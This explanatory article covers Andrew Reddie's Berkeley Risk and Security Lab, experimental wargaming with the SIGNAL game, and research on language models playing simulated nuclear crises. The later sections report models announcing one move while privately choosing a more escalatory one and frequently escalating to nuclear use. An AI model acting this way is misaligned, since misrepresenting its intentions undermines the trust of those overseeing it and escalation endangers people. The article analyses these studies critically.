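# Andrew Reddie on AI security, wargaming and technology policy

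## Reddie's career, his laboratory and the purpose of wargames

Andrew W. Reddie is a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how technology affects international security. He is an associate research professor at the university's Goldman School of Public Policy, and he founded and directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL), which researches subjects including nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. Much of his writing is about wargames, structured exercises in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Armed forces have used wargames since the nineteenth century, largely to train officers and think through plans. Reddie argues that they can also produce evidence that social scientists would accept, if researchers run them as controlled experiments.

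Reddie's profile at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, *Andrew Reddie*, lists a BA, an MA and a 2019 doctorate from Berkeley, and an MPhil in international relations from Oxford. He was already working across departments as a student. *Andrew W. Reddie*, a Defense One author page from those years, places him in political science but also lists affiliations in nuclear engineering and at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and describes him as deputy director of the Nuclear Policy Working Group.

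### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

Reddie launched the lab in 2022, according to the *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024) by the lab's parent institute, the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance. Three senior Berkeley figures joined him as faculty directors: Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security who founded the institute; Michael Nacht, a former assistant secretary of defense; and Chris Hoofnagle, who works on law and technology.

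Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, provided the $1.86 million in seed money. Its *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* explains that few non-governmental groups were studying the dangers of new military technologies, and that Founders Pledge thought Reddie and his colleagues had the contacts to get their findings heard. Founders Pledge also expected the lab to criticise government programmes where they deserved it, and pointed to Reddie's work on hypersonic missiles, in which he accused policymakers of exaggerating and misunderstanding the "arms race". It saw this willingness to criticise as an advantage over research centres that depend on government funding.

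That independence has limits, since Reddie's own research has also drawn on funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation and a consortium of the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Founders Pledge put one of its researchers, Christian Ruhl, on the lab's external advisory board to help keep the lab to its mission. A later and much smaller grant paid for teaching. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* lists $100,000 for a summer 2025 bootcamp, led by Reddie, on red teaming, which means testing an AI model by trying to make it behave harmfully or fail.

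The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab describes its mission as bringing academic research on technology and security into policy. Its parent institute groups the lab's projects under defence analysis, the governance of technology, and industrial policy. Their subjects include the production of plutonium cores for warheads, the bureaucratic politics of the Chinese military, and the role of commercial space companies in war. In February 2023 the lab held a workshop with OpenAI on confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that rivals take to lower the risk of accidental conflict. That December it ran two wargaming sessions at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The lab uses games for teaching as well as research, and runs crisis exercises to train US military and security officials.

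In October 2025 the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (2025) announced a project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, to map how Chinese and American AI development might proceed and where it could lead to escalation. Reddie was still the lab's faculty director in June 2026, when he reviewed a year of AI-related cyberattacks in its podcast episode *Key Takeaways from Anthropic's Year-long Cyber Threat Map* (Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, 2026).

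### Advisory roles and co-authors

Outside the university, Reddie's documented policy roles are fellowships and advisory posts. IGCC lists him as a non-resident fellow at centers in two national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons: Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research and Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center. The parent institute's 2024 report lists his roles at both laboratories as past, so either the fellowships have ended or he also held earlier posts there. Sandia National Laboratories' page *Andrew Reddie* describes him as a pioneer of wargaming in classrooms and in experiments.

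The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank on science and security policy, lists Reddie as Senior Advisor, Artificial Intelligence. As of 2024 he was also a non-resident fellow at Marine Corps University and a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations. Before the lab opened, scholars who later joined it had worked with the State Department's arms control bureau on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Reddie is not known to have testified before the US Congress or the California legislature, and his official biographies list no such testimony.

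Reddie rarely writes alone. His work on wargames is mostly with Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, and other colleagues. He has also written on industrial policy with the political scientist Vinod Aggarwal, and on game design with Ruby Booth of Sandia. The arguments in these articles should be attributed to all the coauthors, not to Reddie alone. He speaks for himself in a podcast interview, McBrien, Reddie and Patja's *Wargaming’s Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (2024), though even there he presents his approach to designing games as one he shares with academic colleagues.

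### How a wargame works

In a seminar game, the organisers present a scenario to two or more teams, often with only a set of slides. Each team argues about what to do, then gives its orders to the white cell, the people who run the game. The white cell judges the moves and writes the next turn. If one team orders a blockade, for example, the white cell decides whether the other side's ships got through, and both teams then have to deal with the result. Play can last from a few hours to a week, and sometimes longer.

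Other games look different. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a guide for officials who commission games, describes some that need no computer model because the outcomes emerge from discussion between the players, and others about combat technology that may rely on complicated models. Some borrow boards, dice and cards from commercial games. All of these are wargames by the criteria Reddie gives in the interview with McBrien and colleagues. The players have a hard problem, their decisions matter inside the game, and the situation carries forward over time. They usually also have an opponent, though they may be working against the scenario alone. A survey question about whether to launch a strike lacks most of this, because the respondent answers once and doesn't have to deal with the consequences.

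A game that fits that description does not have to involve a war. Reddie mentions the oil company Shell, which used scenario exercises to cope with the oil crisis of the 1970s. He has also thought about games on climate change, which are awkward to build because slow warming does not hold players' attention. Designers use a typhoon or a bad fire season instead, which leaves out the gradual part of the problem.

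Modern military wargaming came from Prussia, where commanders in the mid-1800s used written problems to train officers to act without constant direction from the centre. The American officer McCarty Little carried the method to the US Naval War College. Between the world wars, the college gamed a Pacific war against Japan and an Atlantic war against Britain. Nobody particularly expected to fight Britain, but it had the largest navy to practise against. Reddie repeats a famous line attributed to Admiral Chester Nimitz, that nothing the Japanese did in the Pacific came as a surprise except the kamikaze pilots, but warns that it is apocryphal. Even if Nimitz did say it, the line would be weak evidence, because it covers only what the games got right and not all the things the players tried in those years that never happened.

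### Games as a substitute for missing data

During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, and the economist Thomas Schelling used wargames to study grand strategy, including questions about nuclear weapons. The case for wargames is strongest for nuclear war because there is so little other evidence. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war with nuclear weapons, and the only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, were against a country that had none. Researchers studying what makes leaders use nuclear weapons therefore have no set of past cases to compare.

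Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, begin from this gap and list questions that governments are asking despite it: how to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, whether Russia will use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine, whether hypersonic weapons make the world less stable, and whether to let decision-support algorithms into nuclear command. Analysts cannot answer any of these in advance by observation, so they have to generate what social scientists call synthetic data, meaning records of behaviour in an artificial setting.

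Researchers can study a crisis in several ways. A formal model reduces it to a few equations, and in a survey experiment, people say what they would do. A computer simulation can run thousands of wars overnight, but someone has to specify beforehand how the people in it behave. Reddie complains that government modelling over the past 30 years too often assumed a perfectly rational decision-maker, even though stress impairs judgement. In a wargame, real people make the decisions, so their behaviour doesn't have to be specified in advance.

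A newer option is to replace human players with a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. The model can play a crisis as many times as a researcher likes, but it is disputed whether its choices are any guide to what people would do.

A wargame is not equivalent to an observed war. Analysts use games because they lack data, and they would need those same data to check whether the games are right. Reddie acknowledges that wargames are no panacea and says his team also uses surveys and game theory.

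### Teaching, exploration and analysis

Much of the trouble, in Goldblum and Reddie's account, comes from running together three different uses of a game.

The first is teaching. A game can make an idea like deterrence real to students or officers in a way that a lecture cannot, and an instructor can measure how people play before and after a course, though the two note that this presupposes a right way to play. The second is exploration, which is looser. The organisers invite officials and experts to work through a problem, such as how new missile defences might change the calculations of states around the Baltic Sea, and record the conversation and the decisions. They learn what information the players asked for and which capabilities mattered to them, and they may end up with better questions. Most traditional defence gaming is of this kind. The third is analysis, in which the organisers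 start with a specific question and use the game to collect data that answer it.

Goldblum and Reddie say that people often confuse exploration with analysis. In the interview, Reddie describes the same confusion about games meant to give senior officials experience. His example is an incoming US secretary of state. New appointees arrive in January after an election, often knowing little about the bureaucracy they will run, and he thinks few tools prepare them faster than a game. The secretary learns the responsibilities of the post, what information a decision needs, how it feels to decide quickly on poor information, and where staff will take them in an emergency.

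He supports this with a story about Condoleezza Rice, who was national security adviser on 11 September 2001. Rice is supposed to have said that earlier games were very useful that day because they had taught her where she would be taken and whom she would be talking to. Reddie calls this story apocryphal too, so it is weak historical evidence, but it illustrates his point very well. By his telling, none of those games had a plot remotely like the attacks, which did not matter because they taught Rice the routine she needed. A teaching game can therefore do everything its organisers hoped even if its storyline is entirely wrong, so its success is no evidence that the storyline was right.

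It is a mistake to come out of such a game and report that a conflict with China will go the way it went in the game. Reddie says a single play "can't really tell me anything meaningful about outcomes". He gives the example of a think tank's game about Taiwan that made headlines with a casualty figure, which he recalled as 30,000. Some readers objected that the number was far too low and others that it was far too high. One play could not settle the argument, because nobody knew whether 30,000 was near the top, middle or bottom of the range. Different players or a different white cell might have produced another number.

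Taken literally, his verdict is a little too strong. A single play shows that an outcome is possible under that game's rules, which is enough to challenge a planner who had called it impossible. Goldblum and Reddie allow for this when they write that a one-off game represents "a" potential future, though not "the" future or even the most likely one. But a single play can't show how likely an outcome is or what caused it. If a crisis turns nuclear in a game where the players had an AI adviser, there is no way to tell whether the adviser contributed without a matching game that lacked one.

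The people running the game, known as the white cell, can also bias it. They decide what every order leads to, so the result depends on their judgement as well as the players' choices. Goldblum and Reddie warn that, in the worst case, the white cell can steer play towards a conclusion that a sponsor wanted in order to justify a weapons programme. Reddie calls this sponsorship bias the most pernicious flaw he has seen, and says he is one of many in the field who have taken part in games that were skewed towards a sponsor's preferences. He does not say how often this happens, and outsiders would struggle to find out because governments classify much of the data and designers treat many of the games as proprietary.

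## Wargames as controlled experiments

Reddie was still a doctoral student when he, Goldblum and colleagues first proposed turning wargames into experiments in *Next-generation wargames*, a 2018 article in the journal *Science*. They pointed out that cheap game-building software and cloud computing let researchers run a game with huge numbers of players. With methods from experimental social science, they argued, those games could yield large datasets that other researchers could replicate and analyse. Goldblum and Reddie explained the reasoning in more detail in their 2023 essay for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

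### Why a single game cannot show cause

A wargame run only once has no comparison case, and both the white cell and a sponsor can bias it. Pooling old games doesn't supply the comparison. Reddie told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that one game may be about Vietnam and the next about Korea, so nobody can infer anything meaningful from their combined outcomes. Goldblum and Reddie complain that even when organisers run a series, they often change the design between sessions.

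In the interview with McBrien and colleagues, Reddie suggests that wargamers guard against sponsorship bias by warning sponsors beforehand that they may get an unexpected finding, which will still be useful to them.

The missing comparison matters more than the bias, because even a perfectly fair white cell and a disinterested sponsor would not supply it.

### Turning a game into an experiment

The remedy is to run wargames like drug trials. Researchers build two versions of a game, a treatment with the feature they want to study and a control without it, and keep the map, rules and time limits the same. They assign players to versions at random, because otherwise the more aggressive players might collect in one group and make the feature look dangerous. Since people facing the same crisis make different choices, the researchers run both versions many times. They record every move and publish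 the rules and data, so that another team can repeat the experiment, or alter the design and see whether the result holds.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), which Reddie and Goldblum co-wrote, adds a requirement of neutrality. Players need options that would count against the researchers' hypothesis as well as options that would support it. A game in which a nuclear strike is the only way to win would be worthless as a test of escalation. Researchers should also minimize their contact with players so that they don't give away what they expect.

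One of Goldblum and Reddie's examples is decision-support software in nuclear command, meaning software that gathers information or proposes options for the human who decides. To test whether it raises the risk of escalation, researchers might run control games in which a team playing a nuclear-armed government receives reports of a possible attack and has 15 minutes to respond. The treatment teams would get the same reports and time limit, plus a program that ranks their options. The researchers would then count how many games of each kind end in nuclear use.

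In an invented example, players use nuclear weapons in 12 of 40 control games (30%) and 20 of 40 treatment games (50%). The gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from about −1 to 41 points. The software might have no effect, or it might more than double the rate of nuclear use. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points, the researchers would need around 90 games of each kind. If the true rates were 30% and 40%, they would need about 350 of each.

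Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) explain in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that researchers calculate beforehand how many games an experiment needs, that detecting small effects takes more games, and that online play is the practical way to run that many.

Even a clear gap might not be due to the ranking. If the program also summarised the incoming reports, players might have escalated because of the summary, and researchers would need a third version of the game to separate the two effects.

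### SIGNAL and low-yield nuclear weapons

The team's main demonstration is SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), which researchers at Berkeley built with colleagues at the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used it to study an old argument about "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or produce an electromagnetic pulse that knocks out electronics. Supporters think these weapons make deterrence more credible, because an enemy may not believe a threat to answer a small attack with an enormous one. Critics reply that leaders would be more willing to use them, and that an enemy who sees a missile coming can't tell how big its warhead is.

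Three players run the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds they score points for infrastructure, for resources and for holding their home territory. Each round opens with bargaining, in which players chat, trade and threaten one another. They put tokens on the places where they might act and lay action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for construction, but not the exact action, so players can bluff. Players then take turns carrying out the actions they still want, and the round ends with a count of income and points. Fixed rules settle every outcome, so the game has no white cell.

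Green and Purple had nuclear weapons in every game, and Orange had none. In the control games, the two nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In the treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon and a pulse weapon that disabled the infrastructure on one. Players came from a Berkeley social science laboratory, Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay), and a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit. Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 games, 209 control and 216 treatment. They believed this was the largest wargaming dataset anyone had collected.

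In the game, the tailored weapons made almost no difference, raising the odds of nuclear use by a statistically insignificant 2%. The published coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games with or without the extra weapons, and the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −8 to 9 percentage points. A very large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, at least in SIGNAL, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

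Players knew which round was the last, so they could launch in it without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded each game's final round, the increase in the odds grew to 24%, equivalent to a rise from about 61% of games to 66%, but it was still not statistically significant. Players may also have used tailored weapons in place of high-yield ones. Reddie and Goldblum estimated that the odds of high-yield use fell by about 12%, but this was not significant either.

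The clear results came from a separate survey experiment with 208 respondents, who advised an imaginary leader through an adversary's plan to build a military base nearby, an anonymous cyberattack and a nuclear threat. By the published coefficients, about 33% of those who had only high-yield weapons recommended using nuclear weapons, against 64% of those who also had tailored ones. Recommendations to use high-yield weapons fell from about 33% to 20%. Both differences were statistically significant. The first difference may come partly from the questionnaire, because respondents could recommend as many options as they liked and the group with tailored weapons had more nuclear options on its list. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each respondent's top choice, it was no longer significant.

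In the Lawfare essay, Goldblum and Reddie write that they found some support, using the SIGNAL platform, for the idea that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely and also replace high-yield ones. This overstates the game's results, because only the survey gave significant results.

The mismatch is also a problem for the larger argument. Reddie values games over surveys because players face the consequences of their choices, but here the effect nearly vanished when they did. Perhaps the survey exaggerated the danger, or perhaps SIGNAL was a poor test of it, since players used nuclear weapons in 73% of games, whereas no government has used one in war since 1945. Letchford and colleagues put no special penalty on nuclear use, so as not to bias players against it, and left them to develop their own norms. That is reasonable for comparing two versions of a game, but it means the 73% figure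 does not indicate how often real crises would turn nuclear.

Reddie and Goldblum acknowledge that much could depend on the game's design. They ask whether teams would decide differently from individuals, whether ten players would behave like three, and whether other goals or a physical board would change the result. They tested only the case in which both nuclear powers had the same arsenal. Letchford and colleagues report that some players ignored the goals, provoked others for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random.

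Removing the white cell did not remove the designers' judgement. They decided that one weapon destroys six hexagons and another destroys one, and those numbers affect how tempting each weapon is. Because the same rules apply throughout, nobody can tilt an individual game, but a sponsor with influence over the rules could still influence the result. This matters here because the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's warheads, helped pay for the study. Reddie and Goldblum released their data and analysis files, and the rules are public in Lakkaraju, Epifanovskaya and colleagues' *SIGNAL Game Manual*, so a sceptic can change the numbers and run the game again.

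### Analysis, realism and play

A wargame designer wants a game that can test a hypothesis, is faithful to the real world, and absorbs its players, but has to give up some of each to get the others. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) call this the wargamer's trilemma. For example, a game that is ideal for statistics may be dull to play or unlike any real crisis. Boredom also harms the data, because bored players make careless decisions that reveal little about how anyone would act in a crisis.

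Reddie uses dice as an example of how making a game fun can interfere with analysis. Rolling them adds suspense, but the outcome then depends partly on luck, and the researcher is interested in what the player wanted. SIGNAL keeps a little chance, since conventional attacks can fail, and the online version shows players the probability of success before they commit. Offering many actions also makes a game more interesting, but it spreads players' decisions across more options, so researchers need more games to find a pattern.

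Designers who use invented countries give up realism for the sake of analysis. If a game pits blue against red, Reddie says, players caricature what they think Moscow or Beijing would do. Their moves reflect their opinions of Russia or China more than their response to the problem in front of them. Changing the names is not enough, since his team found that players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither had a label. The designers therefore made the SIGNAL map as unlike the real world as they could and avoided having a red country.

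This works well for a general question about a type of weapon, but less well for a question about how American officials would respond to Chinese moves around Taiwan, because the officials' beliefs about Beijing are part of what the researcher needs to measure.

Booth (2023), in *Optimizing Contextual Realism*, suggests that designers list everything they might include in a game, separate the essential from the nice to have, cut the rest, and repeat until the game is simple. She warns that findings apply only to settings that share the realities in the game. Too much detail is also a mistake. Reddie, Booth and colleagues imagine a player running a country who has to choose rations and uniforms for thousands of troops, which would be realistic in a sense but would make the game unplayable for most people.

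Other researchers have struck the balance differently. In the International Crisis War Game, experts spend three hours as members of a national security cabinet, but the adversary follows a script, so the experts' choices in one round don't change the next. Reddie and his co-authors rate the game highly for analysis but worry that players may lose interest. In Island Intercept, a game about cyber operations, live opponents play the United States and China, with an umpire and dice. Reddie and his co-authors find this game more engaging but more open to caricature.

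### Objections from other wargamers

David Banks, academic director of the wargaming network at King's College London, worked on Island Intercept and doubts that experiments should be the model for the field. He has argued that holding games to experimental standards removes most of what is distinctive about them. In *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, a set of slides for wargamers, he notes that most games have loose rules and few repetitions, so they fail a test that was not designed for them. He also objects that the experimental standard can't explain wargaming's past successes.

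Banks proposes other scientific uses for a game. An analyst can work out in detail why a particular game ended as it did, look for the mechanism by which several factors combined to produce an outcome, or use the game to organise what people already know about a problem. These uses give some reason to doubt Goldblum and Reddie's claim that a game without a control can't show cause. If the players in a single game launch a strike and cite the software's advice, that is some evidence that the software contributed, though people are not always reliable about their own motives. Estimating how much the software raises the risk of a strike across many crises would still require Reddie's repeated games.

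The appeal to past successes is weaker because wargamers remember the games that seemed to foresee something, like the naval games in the story about Nimitz, and there is no matching list of games that misled people.

Banks's argument about human adjudication is stronger. In a seminar game, a player can try something the designers never thought of, such as leaking a secret to a newspaper, and the white cell can work out what would follow. A SIGNAL player can say anything in the chat window but can act only through the cards and rules provided. Letchford and colleagues concede that doing without referees forced them to simplify many actions. They accepted this because human rulings vary and because no white cell could have handled hundreds of games. Researchers can still keep some of the seminar format in an experiment. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano ran a seminar-style cyber game with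 more than 250 participants, each of whom received one of four briefing packets, but the players had no live opponent.

The argument over who should play began soon after the *Science* article. Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues responded in the same journal with a letter, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (2019). Reddie and Goldblum cite the letter as questioning whether players from outside the policy elite can answer questions about national security. This is a fair worry about SIGNAL, since Whetzel and colleagues report that most of the recorded sessions came from paid participants, and that people who gather in person tend to give a game more attention than those who play online.

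Reddie and Goldblum respond by citing the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence of a gap between elites and the public. In their own data, they say, education, occupation and knowledge of nuclear issues made only negligible differences to whether a game went nuclear. But their data came from online players who described their own backgrounds, not from a sample of senior officials. Each additional player with a national security background also raised the odds of high-yield nuclear use in a game by about 40%, a statistically significant effect. Reddie and Goldblum tested many such relationships, so this result could be a fluke, but it fits poorly with their description of the differences as "negligible".

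Reddie is less committed to online players than his critics might expect. He told McBrien that he is "fairly sympathetic" to using people whose jobs resemble the roles in the game, but sees a practical problem because no three-star general is going to play a hundred times. He wants a compromise between using experts and having a large number of players. *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* (Reddie, 2024) still listed the choice between elite and ordinary players as an open question.

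A direct test would be to have a few dozen officials play the same game as the online public. SIGNAL's designers came fairly close when they recruited military and national security personnel, along with students, for the board version. But their dataset includes only 32 board games, and a board game took four hours while the online game took one, so any difference in behaviour might have come from the format rather than the players.

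## Games played by AI models

Large language models can play hundreds of wargames in hours and write out reasons for every move. Reddie doubts that such games reveal much about war. He and Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained why in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), a response to alarming headlines about a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London.

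### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three leading models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

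Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced a move in public and chose one in private, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne could therefore compare what each model expected, announced and did. Claude, for example, usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved.

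Panda and Reddie report that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games (20 of 21) and made strategic nuclear threats, meaning threats against cities, in 76% (16 of 21). Both figures match Payne's. Panda and Reddie also write, incorrectly, that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. In Payne's results, at least one side did so in every game, and both sides did in 95%.

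The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because Payne counted every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher options are threats rather than attacks. Payne reports that players made strategic threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 picked a less extreme option that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

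The game also rewarded escalation. Territory shifted each turn towards the side that had chosen the more forceful action, and a large enough gain won the game outright. The scenarios included warnings against backing down. In one, allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and in another, survival required "decisive nuclear action". No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules gave the models little reason to concede.

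GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different storylines, so they may not fully explain the difference. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

### The category-error argument

Panda and Reddie define a wargame as a method for studying human judgement under uncertainty and pressure from an opponent. Players bring professional habits, attitudes to risk and beliefs that they might never mention in an interview, and the discussion afterwards lets them explain what they did. A game between models has no such players, so its data describe the models. Humans still control nuclear weapons, so a nuclear war in the near future would result from human decisions. Panda and Reddie conclude that treating these games as evidence about such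 a war is a category error, because it mistakes the study of human thinking for a search for the best strategy.

The points about who is playing and who controls the weapons are hard to dispute. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that models don't behave enough like people to stand in for them, and only evidence can settle that, whatever the definition of a wargame. Medical researchers learn about human disease from mice because they have checked where the two species respond alike. Payne takes a similar view of models, writing in the preprint that simulation could be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. That is a more ambitious claim than the one Panda and Reddie credit to Payne, that model games cannot teach us about the failings of human decision-makers.

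*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had already compared human experts with AI models in a wargame. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, where a match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action. These counts overstate the similarity, because 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

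The game was also an experiment with three treatments: the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's posture affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o's agreement with the experts is the best result for simulated players, because an experimenter mainly wants to know what difference a treatment makes. However, two of the three treatments had no effect on the experts, and a lack of effect is easy to reproduce.

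The simulated players were poor substitutes in other ways. They rarely disagreed in their discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as having a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that everyone on the team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change its choices. This supports Panda and Reddie, who value wargames partly because people bring different attitudes to them.

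Newer models still differ from human players. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, depending on the model, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often two groups of students would agree. But the drop suggests that models may differ more from people in long games like Payne's, where small differences have many turns to grow.

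The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Panda and Reddie's. Nobody has shown that models are reliable stand-ins for people in a crisis, so Payne's 95% figure is not a forecast of what human leaders would do. A better-calibrated model might help with such a forecast, but that is still an open question.

### Explanations from the training data

Panda and Reddie think the escalation is to be expected, given the text that models learn from. Classic nuclear strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn wrote a great deal about threats and resolve. There is much less writing on how to end a limited nuclear war, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts never become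 training data. Panda and Reddie offer this only as a plausible explanation, and they urge strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

Panda and Reddie also misread Payne's explanation. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that the pressure of a deadline could overcome the restraint. Panda and Reddie say Payne's hypothesis is that the training makes models escalate. In an earlier study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, and the only one without this training escalated the most, which is consistent with Payne's suggestion.

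Some evidence suggests that models draw on what they have read about nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries different associations with nuclear weapons, but could not inspect the training data. Five of the models launched at high rates in every language, and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched more often in French than in English.

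For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In otherwise identical escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This too suggests that the models rely on what they have learned about each country. But public doctrine can also encourage restraint. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

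In the same benchmark, every model chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. Payne's 95% is a share of games rather than answers, and the games averaged about 16 turns, with two players deciding each time. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rules of the game are an obvious candidate for explaining the rest of the gap.

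### League and Dawson's reply

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argue that escalation by AI players comes from the rules of the game. They had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

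League and Dawson suggest that the escalation came from the goal rather than from the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. Payne's 95% rate of nuclear use almost certainly does not carry over to their game, because at that rate the chance of three peaceful games in a row in their first version would be about 1 in 8,000. But three peaceful games would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 60%, so the trials give little idea of how safe the first two versions were.

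The trials also cannot show why the results differed from Payne's. League and Dawson point out that their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu, so the goal is not the only possible explanation. The models and storylines may have mattered too.

Larger experiments confirm that the set-up has a strong effect. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. The basic two-player game ended in war 65% of the time. This rose to 100% when players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, and fell to 42.5% when they could send each other messages. Each version had 80 games and changed one feature. The results are therefore much stronger evidence than League and Dawson's trials, though they concern a far simpler game.

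The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the rules of the game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's study with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One model in one scenario is far too little evidence for that conclusion, but the result does show that a user can change a model's behaviour without retraining it.

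To find the cause, League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. Some games would assign players a goal and others would let them choose their own. Within each group, some players would pick moves from a menu and others would write their moves freely. A few hundred games would show the effect of each feature, and whether an assigned goal has more effect when players also pick from a menu.

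This would be a good test of the game's structure, but it could not rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation, because a single model would have the same training data in every game. Even if giving Red a goal caused all the nuclear use, the model might still have chosen nuclear weapons over other ways to win because of its training data. Researchers would also need to compare models trained on different texts.

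League and Dawson propose further studies to find the point at which models stop reasoning and start reciting history, and to check whether their findings hold for other models. Recitation is a concern because in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

They also complain that most wargames described as analytic have too few control games and do not properly calculate statistical significance or account for bias. This criticism applies to their own trials, as they more or less admit, but largely not to Reddie's SIGNAL experiment, which had 425 games and a control group. They add that running one model a thousand times will neither remove nor reveal its bias.

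### People and models in the same game

Panda and Reddie are much more positive about AI as an assistant in games played by people. A language model could draft scenarios and the news players receive between rounds, prepare answers to their likely questions, and look for inconsistencies before play begins. During the game, it could help players think through an adversary's likely responses, or help the white cell judge an unusual move. Afterwards, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns, including cases where players' stated reasons did not fit their decisions. League and Dawson agree with all of this.

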